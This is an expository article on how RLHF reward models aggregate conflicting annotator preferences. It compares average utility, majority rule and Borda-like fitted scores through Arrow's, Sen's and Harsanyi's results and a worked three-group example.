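# Combining conflicting preference judgements: average utility, pairwise scores and majority rule

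## Why conflicting judgements need an aggregation rule

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, developed around elections, committees and the division of goods. It also applies to language models, because developers ask people which of a model's responses they prefer and then train the model on the answers. Because people disagree and their answers are used to train a single model, the training procedure contains a rule for resolving their disagreements, whether or not anyone chose it.

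The main candidate rules are older than computing. Jean-Charles de Borda in 1781 and the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 studied voting, where people rank the options without stating how much they care. Their contemporary Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up the well-being of everyone affected. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces voting theory to Borda and Condorcet, and traditional welfare economics to Bentham. A developer training a language model can average people's utilities, as Bentham would have, or decide each pair of responses by majority, as Condorcet did. The most common practice is to give each response one score, fitted to all the comparisons, which under ideal conditions ranks responses by Borda's method.

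### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already write, usually after fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Such a model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy before preference training is called the reference policy.

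For a given prompt, the developer then draws two responses from a comparison pool, often a sample of the model's own output, and an annotator picks the better one. This pairwise comparison records which response won but not by how much. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response x to response y is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

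P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by 1 has a probability of about 73%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), which is large when the loser has the higher score, and the developer minimises the total. The developer needs a reward model because annotators see only a tiny sample of what a language model can write. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model has to generalise to responses that were never compared, untried prompts and people who weren't asked.

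Finally the developer trains the policy to give responses that score well, while holding it near the reference policy. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy and π₀ the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. The policy that maximises this quantity gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, targets the same policy without a separate reward model.

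Because of the exponential in that formula, a nearly even split among annotators can become a nearly certain answer from the model. Suppose a prompt has two responses, x and y, which the reference policy gives equally often, and 55% of comparisons favour x. The fitted gap in score is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With λ at 0.1, the ideal trained policy gives x about seven times as often as y. With λ at 0.05, the ratio is about 55 to 1. For the same reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

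### Noise and disagreement

A 55 to 45 split between x and y can arise in two ways. Everyone may have the same slight preference for x and answer a little erratically, or 55% of people may firmly prefer x and 45% firmly prefer y.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, notes that one person may answer the same question differently because of fatigue, mood, the framing of the question or the examples they saw earlier. It cites doctors, whose prescribing changes over the working day as they tire. A system that learned equally from all their decisions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement.

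If there is one underlying preference and each answer is a noisy reading of it, a thousand answers locate it better than ten. But if the answers come from two camps that want different things, collecting more of them gives a better estimate of each camp's size without resolving the disagreement.

Asking the same people again would show whether a 55–45 split comes from random answers or from firm, opposing preferences. People with firm preferences would repeat their earlier answer every time, whereas people who all answered at random with the same 55–45 odds would repeat it only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). Ordinary feedback data rarely allow this check, because each annotator sees a small part of the pool and few annotators see each response.

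Under the Bradley–Terry model, if response x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, then x must beat z about 69% of the time, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If each person instead has a consistent ranking of the three responses, the same two shares of 60% allow the proportion who prefer x to z to be anything from 20% to 100%, depending on how many people hold each ranking. A large departure from 69% is therefore further evidence that a single quality scale with noise does not describe these people.

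The loss function takes in only winners and losers, so 55 wins out of 100 have the same effect on the score whether they come from wavering individuals or from opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues say the procedure is usually read as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. That reading is reasonable for many tasks. If the question is which of two proofs contains an error, the dissenters are mistaken, and pooling answers helps to outvote the mistakes. The reading is much less reasonable if the question is how blunt a reply to a grieving person should be, because two careful annotators may want different things without either having made an error.

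In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) divide preference modelling into two problems: generalisation, which extends known preferences to new outputs, and aggregation, which combines the preferences of different people. They argue that research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with generalisation, which is enough only if annotators have no meaningful disagreements. Even if a reward model accurately predicts the pooled answers on new data, the method used to pool them may be wrong.

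A training target embodies an aggregation rule because fitting a reward model to conflicting preferences settles the disputes between them. If the model scores x above y, the dispute has been settled against the people who prefer y. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules, which developers often adopt without examining them as such. A developer may pick the logistic loss because it is convenient to optimise, but the choice still affects whose preferences win.

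Developers could partly avoid the problem by dropping the single target and training a separate model for each person. The Stanford chapter distinguishes private preferences, which concern a person's own experience, from "nosy" ones, which concern what others receive. A personal model can satisfy a private preference, such as one for short answers, without affecting anyone else. But a personal model that refuses to explain bomb-making does little for someone who wants no model to explain it. Preferences about safety, privacy and the treatment of third parties are largely nosy, so conflicts between them need a collective decision even when every user has their own model.

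### An example with three responses

A small example shows how the rules differ. One prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, and the population has three groups. Everyone in a group feels the same way about the responses. The numbers are utilities, which measure how good a response is for one person.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Order of preference |
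|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 25% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | C, B, A |

The last column contains only ordinal information, meaning the order in which a person ranks the responses. The utilities also contain cardinal information, because the gap between a person's utilities for two responses is their preference intensity, or how strongly they prefer one to the other. For a member of group 3, the gap from B up to C (0.90) is nine times the gap from A up to B (0.10).

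That statement compares one person's utility gaps with each other. Comparing the gaps of different people also requires assuming that a unit of utility means the same for each of them. The example makes this assumption, so we can say that a member of group 3 cares eighteen times as much about having C instead of B (a gap of 0.90) as a member of group 1 cares about having A instead of B (a gap of 0.05). Whether anyone could establish the assumption for real people is a separate and long-standing question.

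Everyone in the example reports their true order on every pair, so there is no noise, and all the conflict in the answers is disagreement. The answers follow from the last column of the table. Group 1 prefers A to both B and C, while groups 2 and 3 prefer both B and C to A. Groups 1 and 2 agree on the order of B and C, and group 3 disagrees with them.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Majority margin |
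|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% (group 1) | 45% (groups 2 and 3) | 0.10 |
| A against C | 55% (group 1) | 45% (groups 2 and 3) | 0.10 |
| B against C | 80% (groups 1 and 2) | 20% (group 3) | 0.60 |

The majority margin is the share of people who prefer the first response of a pair minus the share who prefer the second. It doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so every entry in this second table would stay the same if group 3 valued C at 0.11 instead of 1.00.

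### Arrow's theorem

Each person's ranking in the example is transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a procedure using only people's rankings cannot, in general, guarantee a transitive collective ranking while also treating people fairly.

Arrow's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it, is that no procedure for combining individual rankings of more than two alternatives satisfies all five of the following conditions. Unrestricted Domain requires the procedure to accept any combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties. Social Ordering requires the result to be a complete and transitive ranking, again with ties allowed. Weak Pareto requires that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking does too. Nondictatorship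 requires that no one person's strict preferences always become the collective ones. Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on how people rank x against y.

The theorem shows that every rule based only on people's rankings fails at least one of the conditions. It does not show that collective decisions are impossible or that all rules are equally bad. The useful question about any particular rule is which conditions it fails. A reward model, for instance, always satisfies Social Ordering, because its scores are numbers and numbers are always transitively ordered. If its only inputs are people's rankings, it must fail at least one of the other conditions.

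Majority rule violates Social Ordering because pairwise majorities can form a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. It meets the other four conditions, including Independence, since a vote between x and y doesn't depend on how people rank z. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, such as cold, warm and hot porridge, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. A developer who relies on that result keeps Social Ordering but gives up Unrestricted Domain, because they are assuming that annotators' preferences will fit this pattern.

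Borda's rule violates Independence. It gives each response one point for every response that a person ranks below it, and adds up the points across people. If three people have the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, each response gets three points, so x and z tie. If their rankings change to yxz, zxy and yzx, the scores become four for y, three for z and two for x. This puts z ahead of x, even though each person still ranks x and z in the same order as before.

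It is debatable how serious a fault this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how little anyone has written over the decades to justify Independence, and reports an objection from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. In the 2000 American presidential election, the condition would forbid the collective ranking of Gore and Bush to depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot and hardly irrelevant. Ranking Nader between the two may indicate how far apart a voter considers them. But a rule that uses such information is easier to manipulate, because voters can hurt a rival of their favourite by insincerely ranking it last. In preference training, the third options are whatever other responses are in the comparison pool. The developer controls that pool, which seems a better reason to worry about Independence than most of those in the older literature.

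### Sen's reply

Arrow allowed only rankings in his framework because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Most economists agreed with him. Lionel Robbins had written in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and by the 1940s many economists had stopped comparing people's utilities.

Sen argued that the impossibility comes from this shortage of information. If utilities can be compared between people, some procedures meet all of Arrow's other requirements. Cardinal utility alone is not enough. The impossibility remains even if the gaps between each person's utilities are meaningful, as long as they can't be compared with anyone else's. Limited comparisons can be enough. Knowing only who is worse off than whom allows a consistent rule, such as choosing the option under which the worst-off person does best. The comparisons also don't have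 to be exact. Sen's example is that we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without being able to put a figure on either.

Average utility avoids the problem in this way. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers, that people's utilities must have a common unit, though each person may have their own zero point. If each person's utility u is replaced by a·u + b, where a is positive and the same for everyone and b differs from person to person, the average for every response is multiplied by a and shifted by the same constant, so the ranking of the responses doesn't change. If a may also differ from person to person, the ranking can depend on the values chosen. For example, dividing group 3's utilities by ten changes nothing about its members' own preferences but cuts their influence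 on the average to a tenth.

Average utility keeps Social Ordering, Weak Pareto, Nondictatorship and an unrestricted domain. It also keeps Independence, in the sense that the comparison of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y. It drops the restriction to rankings, which Arrow built into his framework before he stated any conditions. Hall and colleagues show that Independence fails again if the common unit is created artificially, by stretching each person's utilities to fill the same range. In their example, two outcomes tie until the figures for a third outcome change, which alters the ranges and puts one of the two ahead.

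Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising escape from Arrow's result. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less satisfied with it. He argues that even when both the gaps and the levels of people's utilities are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. Preference training faces a more immediate difficulty. Sen observes that votes offer no direct way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and a pairwise comparison is a vote between two responses. A developer who wants to average utilities therefore has to ask annotators for more than pairwise choices, or make assumptions that turn those choices into utilities.

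## Averaging utilities

Under average utility, each response x receives the score

ū(x) = (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for x and n is the number of people. The response with the highest score wins. In the example each group contributes its utility multiplied by its share of the population.

| Response | From group 1 (55%) | From group 2 (25%) | From group 3 (20%) | Average utility |
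|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3300 | 0.0750 | 0 | 0.4050 |
| B | 0.3025 | 0.1000 | 0.0200 | 0.4225 |
| C | 0.2750 | 0.0875 | 0.2000 | 0.5625 |

C wins, although 55% of people rank it last. Replacing B with C lowers utility by only 0.05 for each member of groups 1 and 2, who make up 80% of the population, so the average falls by 0.04. Each member of group 3 gains 0.90, which raises the average by 0.18. C therefore leads B by 0.14.

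Average utilities are numbers, like a reward model's scores, so ranking by them can never produce a cycle. The gaps between them also add up. C leads B by 0.14 and B leads A by 0.0175, so C leads A by 0.1575. Majority margins don't add up this way. In the example, A beats B by 0.10 and B beats C by 0.60, but A beats C by only 0.10.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham gave no argument for adding up people's well-being rather than combining it in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he derived a sum of utilities from assumptions about how to choose under risk.

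An interviewer can measure preference intensity by asking about risky choices. Suppose a member of group 3 is asked what chance of getting C, with A otherwise, would be as good as getting B for certain. If the answer is 10%, the person's utility for B lies a tenth of the way from A to C, as it does in the example (0, 0.10 and 1.00). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this method works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries (prospects with known probabilities) satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Such a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The relative sizes of the gaps between these von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities are meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

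Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore orders lotteries by the sum of people's expected VNM utilities, provided each person's unit of utility is suitably chosen.

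The proof assumes unanimity, which implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give every person the same expected utility. Overall value therefore depends only on individual expected utilities. Choosing between two lotteries by a fair coin toss gives each person an expected utility halfway between those of the two lotteries, and the overall value must also be halfway between theirs. Only a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property. Unanimity also implies that every weight is positive.

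The premises exclude alternatives such as a rule that favours the worst-off. Suppose a planner values each outcome at the utility of whoever does worse, and ranks lotteries by the expected value of this minimum. A coin toss that gives either Ann 1 and Bob 0, or the reverse, scores 0 because somebody gets 0 either way, whereas a certain outcome worth 0.4 to each of them scores 0.4. But Ann and Bob both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the planner's ranking contradicts their unanimous preference.

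Peter Diamond disputed the expected utility premise in 1967. He argued that a planner with one indivisible good and two equally deserving people may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving the good directly to one of them. Expected utility theory forbids that preference if the two outcomes are equally good. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected to the unanimity premise, arguing that people have authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact. Their objection has some force for preference training, since annotators may agree on a response because they share a mistaken belief about it.

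### The objection from Sen and Weymark

Even if the premises hold, the theorem gives a sum of VNM utilities, while utilitarianism is a claim about the sum of well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown these to be the same. A person who is indifferent between B for certain and a 10% chance of C has a VNM utility of 0.10 for B. But B could still take them 30% of the way from A to C in well-being, if they enjoy gambling. Both scales put A, B and C in the same order, and the axioms of expected utility theory don't determine which one measures the person's well-being.

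Harsanyi never really answered Sen's objection. He replied that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while avoiding the word, and called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves offers a better defence, arguing that before decision theory "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong. She compares this to the size of cubes. Everyone agrees on which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't decide between them. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague word precise and then proved something about it. The VNM scale is a sensible way to make it precise because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for a person's sake, and so has some connection with how much a change matters to them. Greaves calls her case for this reading of "well-being" somewhat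 inconclusive.

Greaves concedes another gap in the argument, which matters more for combining annotators' preferences. Each person's VNM utilities have their own arbitrary unit, so the theorem establishes at most that overall good is a weighted sum of well-being, without determining the weights. A developer could accept all of Harsanyi's premises and still not know whether to count group 3's utilities in full or at a tenth of their value.

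### Choosing a common unit

In the example, that choice determines the winner. If we multiply all of group 3's utilities by k and leave the other groups' unchanged, C wins when k is above 0.222, B wins when k is between 0.125 and 0.222, and A wins when k is below 0.125. The case for using the average therefore depends on how good the reason is for treating one person's unit of utility as equal to another's.

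A common solution is range normalisation, which sets the utility of each person's worst response to 0 and their best to 1. In the example, Groups 1 and 2 each have a range of 0.10, so their gaps grow tenfold. Group 3's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so they don't change.

| Response | Group 1 (55%) | Group 2 (25%) | Group 3 (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.545 |
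| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |

A now wins narrowly and C comes last. This method is appealing because it gives everyone the same maximum influence, but it assumes that the difference between their best and worst responses matters equally to everyone, which is false in the example as first described. With only two responses, range normalisation reduces to majority voting, since each person gives 1 to the response they prefer and 0 to the other.

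*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows what a developer must accept to justify this kind of scaling. Suppose the collective ranking must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, respect unanimity and not depend on who holds which preferences. No rule can meet these requirements and also satisfy two conditions from Arrow's framework. The first is that preferences over options outside the menu don't affect the ranking, and the second is that removing an option from the menu never changes how the remaining options compare. Relaxing either condition a little leaves exactly one rule, provided that there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. If removing options may matter, the rule scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the options on the menu. If preferences over options outside the menu may matter, it scales them over every option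 that could have been on the menu.

They borrow a case from David Pearce to show why the wider range can be attractive. Five kindergarten children face a choice between x and y. Four prefer x, under which they get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If utilities are scaled over x and y alone, each child's preference counts equally and the rule picks x by four to one. If they are scaled over a larger set of possibilities, including ones in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy gets very little weight.

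The same thing happens with A, B and C if the set of possible responses includes a fourth, D, which is abusive and worth 0 to everyone. Measured from 0 to 1 over all four responses, group 1's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0.917 and 0.833, because the differences between them are small compared with the distance to D. The averages are then 0.738 for A, 0.774 for B and 0.877 for C, so C again has the highest average. A developer who normalises ranges therefore has to decide which responses define the range, and can change the winner by adding a bad response that nobody would choose.

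Equal-variance scaling divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, usually after subtracting their mean. It is less sensitive than range normalisation to a single extreme response, but it depends on every response in the set, including near-duplicates. The scaled averages for A, B and C are 0.204, 0.188 and −0.392. A wins again because this scaling also cuts group 3's weight relative to the others to about an eleventh.

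A third approach gives everyone the same rating scale and doesn't rescale their answers. In range voting, voters score each candidate between 0 and 1, and the highest total wins. People who care little can show this by keeping their scores close together, but they can also exaggerate by spreading them out. If members of group 1 reported 1 for A and 0 for B and C while everyone else answered truthfully, A's average would be 0.625 and C's would fall to 0.2875.

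Two other proposals would take a shared unit from outside the scale. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If that increment counts the same for everyone, a utility gap can be measured as a number of increments. A developer would still need a way to count the increments between two paragraphs of text.

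Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define utilities as comparable when they share a measurement unit. In the simplest case the unit is a good, and t more units of it always raise everyone's utility by t. More abstract changes can also serve as the unit. They prove that if people's preferences obey expected utility theory and are varied enough, a sum of comparable utilities must amount to Harsanyi's sum, the range-normalised sum, the Nash social welfare function (which adds up logarithms of utilities), or a simple combination of these. The remaining units generally produce different rankings of the options, and Caradonna and Raines leave the choice between them to further economic or ethical argument. They also do not claim that utilities with a common unit measure how happy anyone is.

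### Learning an average from ratings

A developer who has settled on a scale needs numbers to put on it. The simplest data are ratings. Suppose many people rate a response, with uᵢ the rating from person i, and the developer fits a score s by least squares, which means choosing s to minimise the average squared error. That error splits into two parts:

average of (s − uᵢ)² = (s − ū)² + variance of the ratings

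The variance doesn't depend on s, so the error is smallest when s equals the mean rating ū. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for a whole set of responses in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If the model can give every response any score, the developer can treat the responses separately, because each score affects only its own term in the total error. A neural network trained on a limited sample only approximates this result.

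The developer can recover the average without knowing who gave which rating, but anonymous pairwise comparisons are not always enough to recover it.

This result depends on squaring the errors. If the developer minimised the average absolute error instead, each score would equal the median rating. Group 1 contains more than half the population in the example, so the median rating always comes from that group, and the scores would be 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C. A would win regardless of how intense groups 2 and 3 said their preferences were.

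Least squares recovers the mean of people's ratings, which may differ from the mean of their utilities. Suppose rater i reports aᵢ·uᵢ(x) + bᵢ, where aᵢ is how widely they spread their ratings and bᵢ is how generous they are. The mean rating then weights each rater's utilities by aᵢ, so someone who uses the whole scale for every task has several times the influence of someone with the same utilities who stays near the middle.

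Generosity is harmless if everyone rates every response, because it raises all the scores equally, but annotators usually rate only a few. If B went to raters who add 0.20 to everything, while A and C went to neutral raters, B's average would rise to 0.6225 and overtake C's. Assigning responses to raters at random makes this error shrink as the number of raters grows. It does not correct for differences in how widely raters spread their scores, and the effect of those differences would persist even with unlimited data.

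Rating scales are also coarse. On a five-point scale with steps at 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, members of group 1 would have to give all three responses 0.50, since 0.60 and 0.55 both round down to it. 55% of the population would then appear indifferent. C would still win, but the same rounding could change the winner in a closer contest.

Even when ratings are faithful, people with extreme utilities move the average most. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard regression's sensitivity to strong preferences as an advantage when a minority has a lot at stake, but warn that catering to the most extreme part of a population could be dangerous.

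### Estimating utilities from choices

A developer can infer each person's utilities from their choices instead of asking for ratings, and then average the results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) examines which ways of combining such estimates make sense. It divides the population into types, each with its own reward function u_g, which serves as the type's utility function. A member of type g prefers x to y with probability σ(u_g(x) − u_g(y)), where σ is the same function for every type, such as the logistic function.

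Under this model, choices depend only on the differences between utilities. Even unlimited data about group 3 couldn't distinguish its utilities of 0, 0.10 and 1.00 from 0.50, 0.60 and 1.50. Shirali and colleagues therefore require that adding a constant to all of a type's utilities doesn't change the trained policy that a combined score leads to.

Choosing the response that is best for the worst-off group fails this test. In the original example, the lowest group utility is 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.35 for C, so C wins. Adding 0.50 to all of group 3's utilities changes these minimums to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, so B wins. The average passes because the same change adds 0.10 to every response's score.

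Shirali and colleagues prove that only affine combinations pass, meaning a weighted sum of the types' utilities plus a constant. Let r be the list of the types' utilities for a response, and f(r) the combined score. Adding the same list of constants c to two responses' utilities must leave the gap between their combined scores unchanged, so f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁) for some function ψ. Setting c to −r₁ shows that f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r), so ψ(r + d) = ψ(r) + ψ(d) for any r and d. If f is continuous, or always rises with its inputs, ψ must be a weighted sum.

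Their proposition, as worded, requires only that the ranking stay fixed, which is slightly too weak. The cube of a weighted sum would also meet this requirement. Requiring an unchanged policy excludes the cube, because the trained policy depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order.

Several assumptions limit what this shows:

- The set of responses must be rich enough for the types' utilities to take any value within some interval.
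- The combined score of a response may depend only on utilities for that response. Range normalisation falls outside the result for this reason, since it also looks at each person's best and worst responses.
- The weights remain open, as they did in Harsanyi's theorem. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weight for every person because anything else would need a strong justification.

The most important assumption is that σ is the same for everyone. This gives utilities a common unit, because a given utility gap then means the same chance of choosing the better response for every person. If people differ in inverse temperature (β), which measures how closely their choices follow their utilities, their choices determine only the product of β and the gap. A person with a gap of 0.90 and a β of 1 chooses the same way as a person with a gap of 0.09 and a β of 10. A developer who assumes the same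 σ for both will infer equal gaps, overstating how much the steadier chooser cares relative to the other.

This approach also requires knowing which choices came from the same person or type of person. Shirali and colleagues conclude that learning the average efficiently requires individualised reward models, which take more training and storage.

Averaging utilities is much less demanding when people's preferences depend on a few known features. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) built a system for this case in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people how a heart-transplant programme should trade off six outcomes, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Each question showed two sets of outcomes, and respondents chose one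 or said it was too close to call.

The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the algorithm picks the next question to narrow down the rest. Comparisons can therefore reveal intensity within one person, because someone who repeatedly accepts a small loss on one outcome for a gain on another shows the rate at which they would trade them. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average. Their estimated utilities predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80.0% excluding answers of "too close to call".

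Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and at most 0.12 for anything else. They trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility and simulated it on American records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy and 92% for one that simply maximises years of life gained. These percentages measure how well each policy serves the averaged preferences. The respondents came from academic communities, so the average may not represent the public.

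The answers also don't show how much each respondent cares compared with the others, so Zilberstein and colleagues had to choose a common scale. They describe scaling each person's six weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The choice doesn't change how any one person's outcomes are ranked, but it can affect an average. If the squares add up to 1, the weights total about 2.45 for a respondent who values all six outcomes equally, but only 1 for a respondent who cares about a single outcome.

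## Fitting one score to pairwise comparisons

Most developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons without estimating individual utilities. This implicitly combines people's preferences by some rule, which is easiest to identify in an ideal case where the developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt and can give each response any score.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

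Let q(y) be the share of the comparison pool that consists of response y, and let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Ties count as half, so P(y, y) = 1/2. If the developer draws both responses of each pair from the pool, the average loss is proportional to

L(r) = −Σ q(y) · q(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and σ is the logistic function. Raising r(y) slightly changes L at the rate

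q(y) · Σ q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

where the sum now runs over the opponents z. The bracket is the win rate that the model predicts for y against z, minus the actual one. At the minimum this rate of change is zero for every response, so

Σ q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ q(z) · P(y, z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, its average win rate against responses drawn from the pool. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

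The derivation assumes that the developer minimises the loss and that annotators compare every response with the same mix of alternatives. It does not assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. If annotators mostly saw one response next to weak alternatives, the function on the left would differ between responses, and the scores could rank responses differently from the win rates.

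If a response wins every comparison, no finite score is best for it, because the loss keeps falling as its score rises. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty on squared scores, (μ/2) · Σ r(y)². *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, when all responses are equally common in the pool, a response's observed average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus μ · r(y). That sum rises with r(y), so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda ranking.

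The equality of observed and predicted win rates appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on rating players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. Halpern and colleagues, who trace this history, note that all of them assumed the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three co-authors connected the fitted ranking to Borda voting in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for human feedback in which annotators disagree.

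The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, which minimises the same loss. For the ideal trained policy π, the score r(y) equals λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response. Direct preference optimisation substitutes this expression for r(y) in the Bradley–Terry loss and fits π directly. The constant cancels because the loss contains only differences between scores. The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) follows the Borda order, rather than the probability π(y) itself. A response with the highest Borda score can therefore still be rare after training if the reference policy almost never gives it.

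### The fitted scores in the example

Suppose the developer draws A, B and C equally often.

| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | – | 0.65 | 0 |

If we add 0.5 to each response's sum for its tie with itself, then divide by three, we get Borda scores of 0.533 for A, 0.583 for B and 0.383 for C. The fitted scores put the responses in the same order. Only the differences between fitted scores matter, so we can set C's to 0.

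B gets the highest score, although 55% of people prefer A to B and C has the highest average utility. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 55% of the time, the reverse of the actual result, and that B beats C 70% of the time instead of 80%. These errors cancel, so B's two predicted win rates have the same sum as the actual ones, 1.25. No three scores could match all three win rates, because A's 55% against B and B's 80% against C would imply that A beats C 83% of the time, and the actual figure is 55%.

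### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fitted ranking agrees with average utility. A person's utility for response y is ū(y) + e(y), where ū(y) is the average across people and e(y) is that person's deviation from it. The deviations must be independent across responses and identically distributed, and the difference between two deviations must have some chance of falling just above zero. The share of people who prefer y to z is the chance that e(z) − e(y) is smaller than ū(y) − ū(z). This share depends only on the gap between the two averages, so a response with a higher average does better against the pool.

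The condition suits random errors of judgement but not a population divided into camps, where a person's deviation on one response is a good predictor of their deviations on the others. In the example, anyone whose utility for C is 0.44 above the mean belongs to group 3, so their utility for A must be 0.41 below the mean.

The fit can fail to put the response with the highest average utility first, even when every majority prefers the response with the higher average. Suppose that group 1's utilities for A, B and C were 1, 0.5 and 0, instead of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The averages would be 0.625 for A, 0.395 for B and 0.288 for C, which matches the order given by the three majority contests. But nobody's ranking would change, so the comparisons would be the same as before and the fit would still put B first.

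The two versions of group 1 also show why a better algorithm could not solve the problem. Both populations produce identical comparisons, but C has the highest average utility in one and A in the other. An algorithm given only anonymous comparisons must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one.

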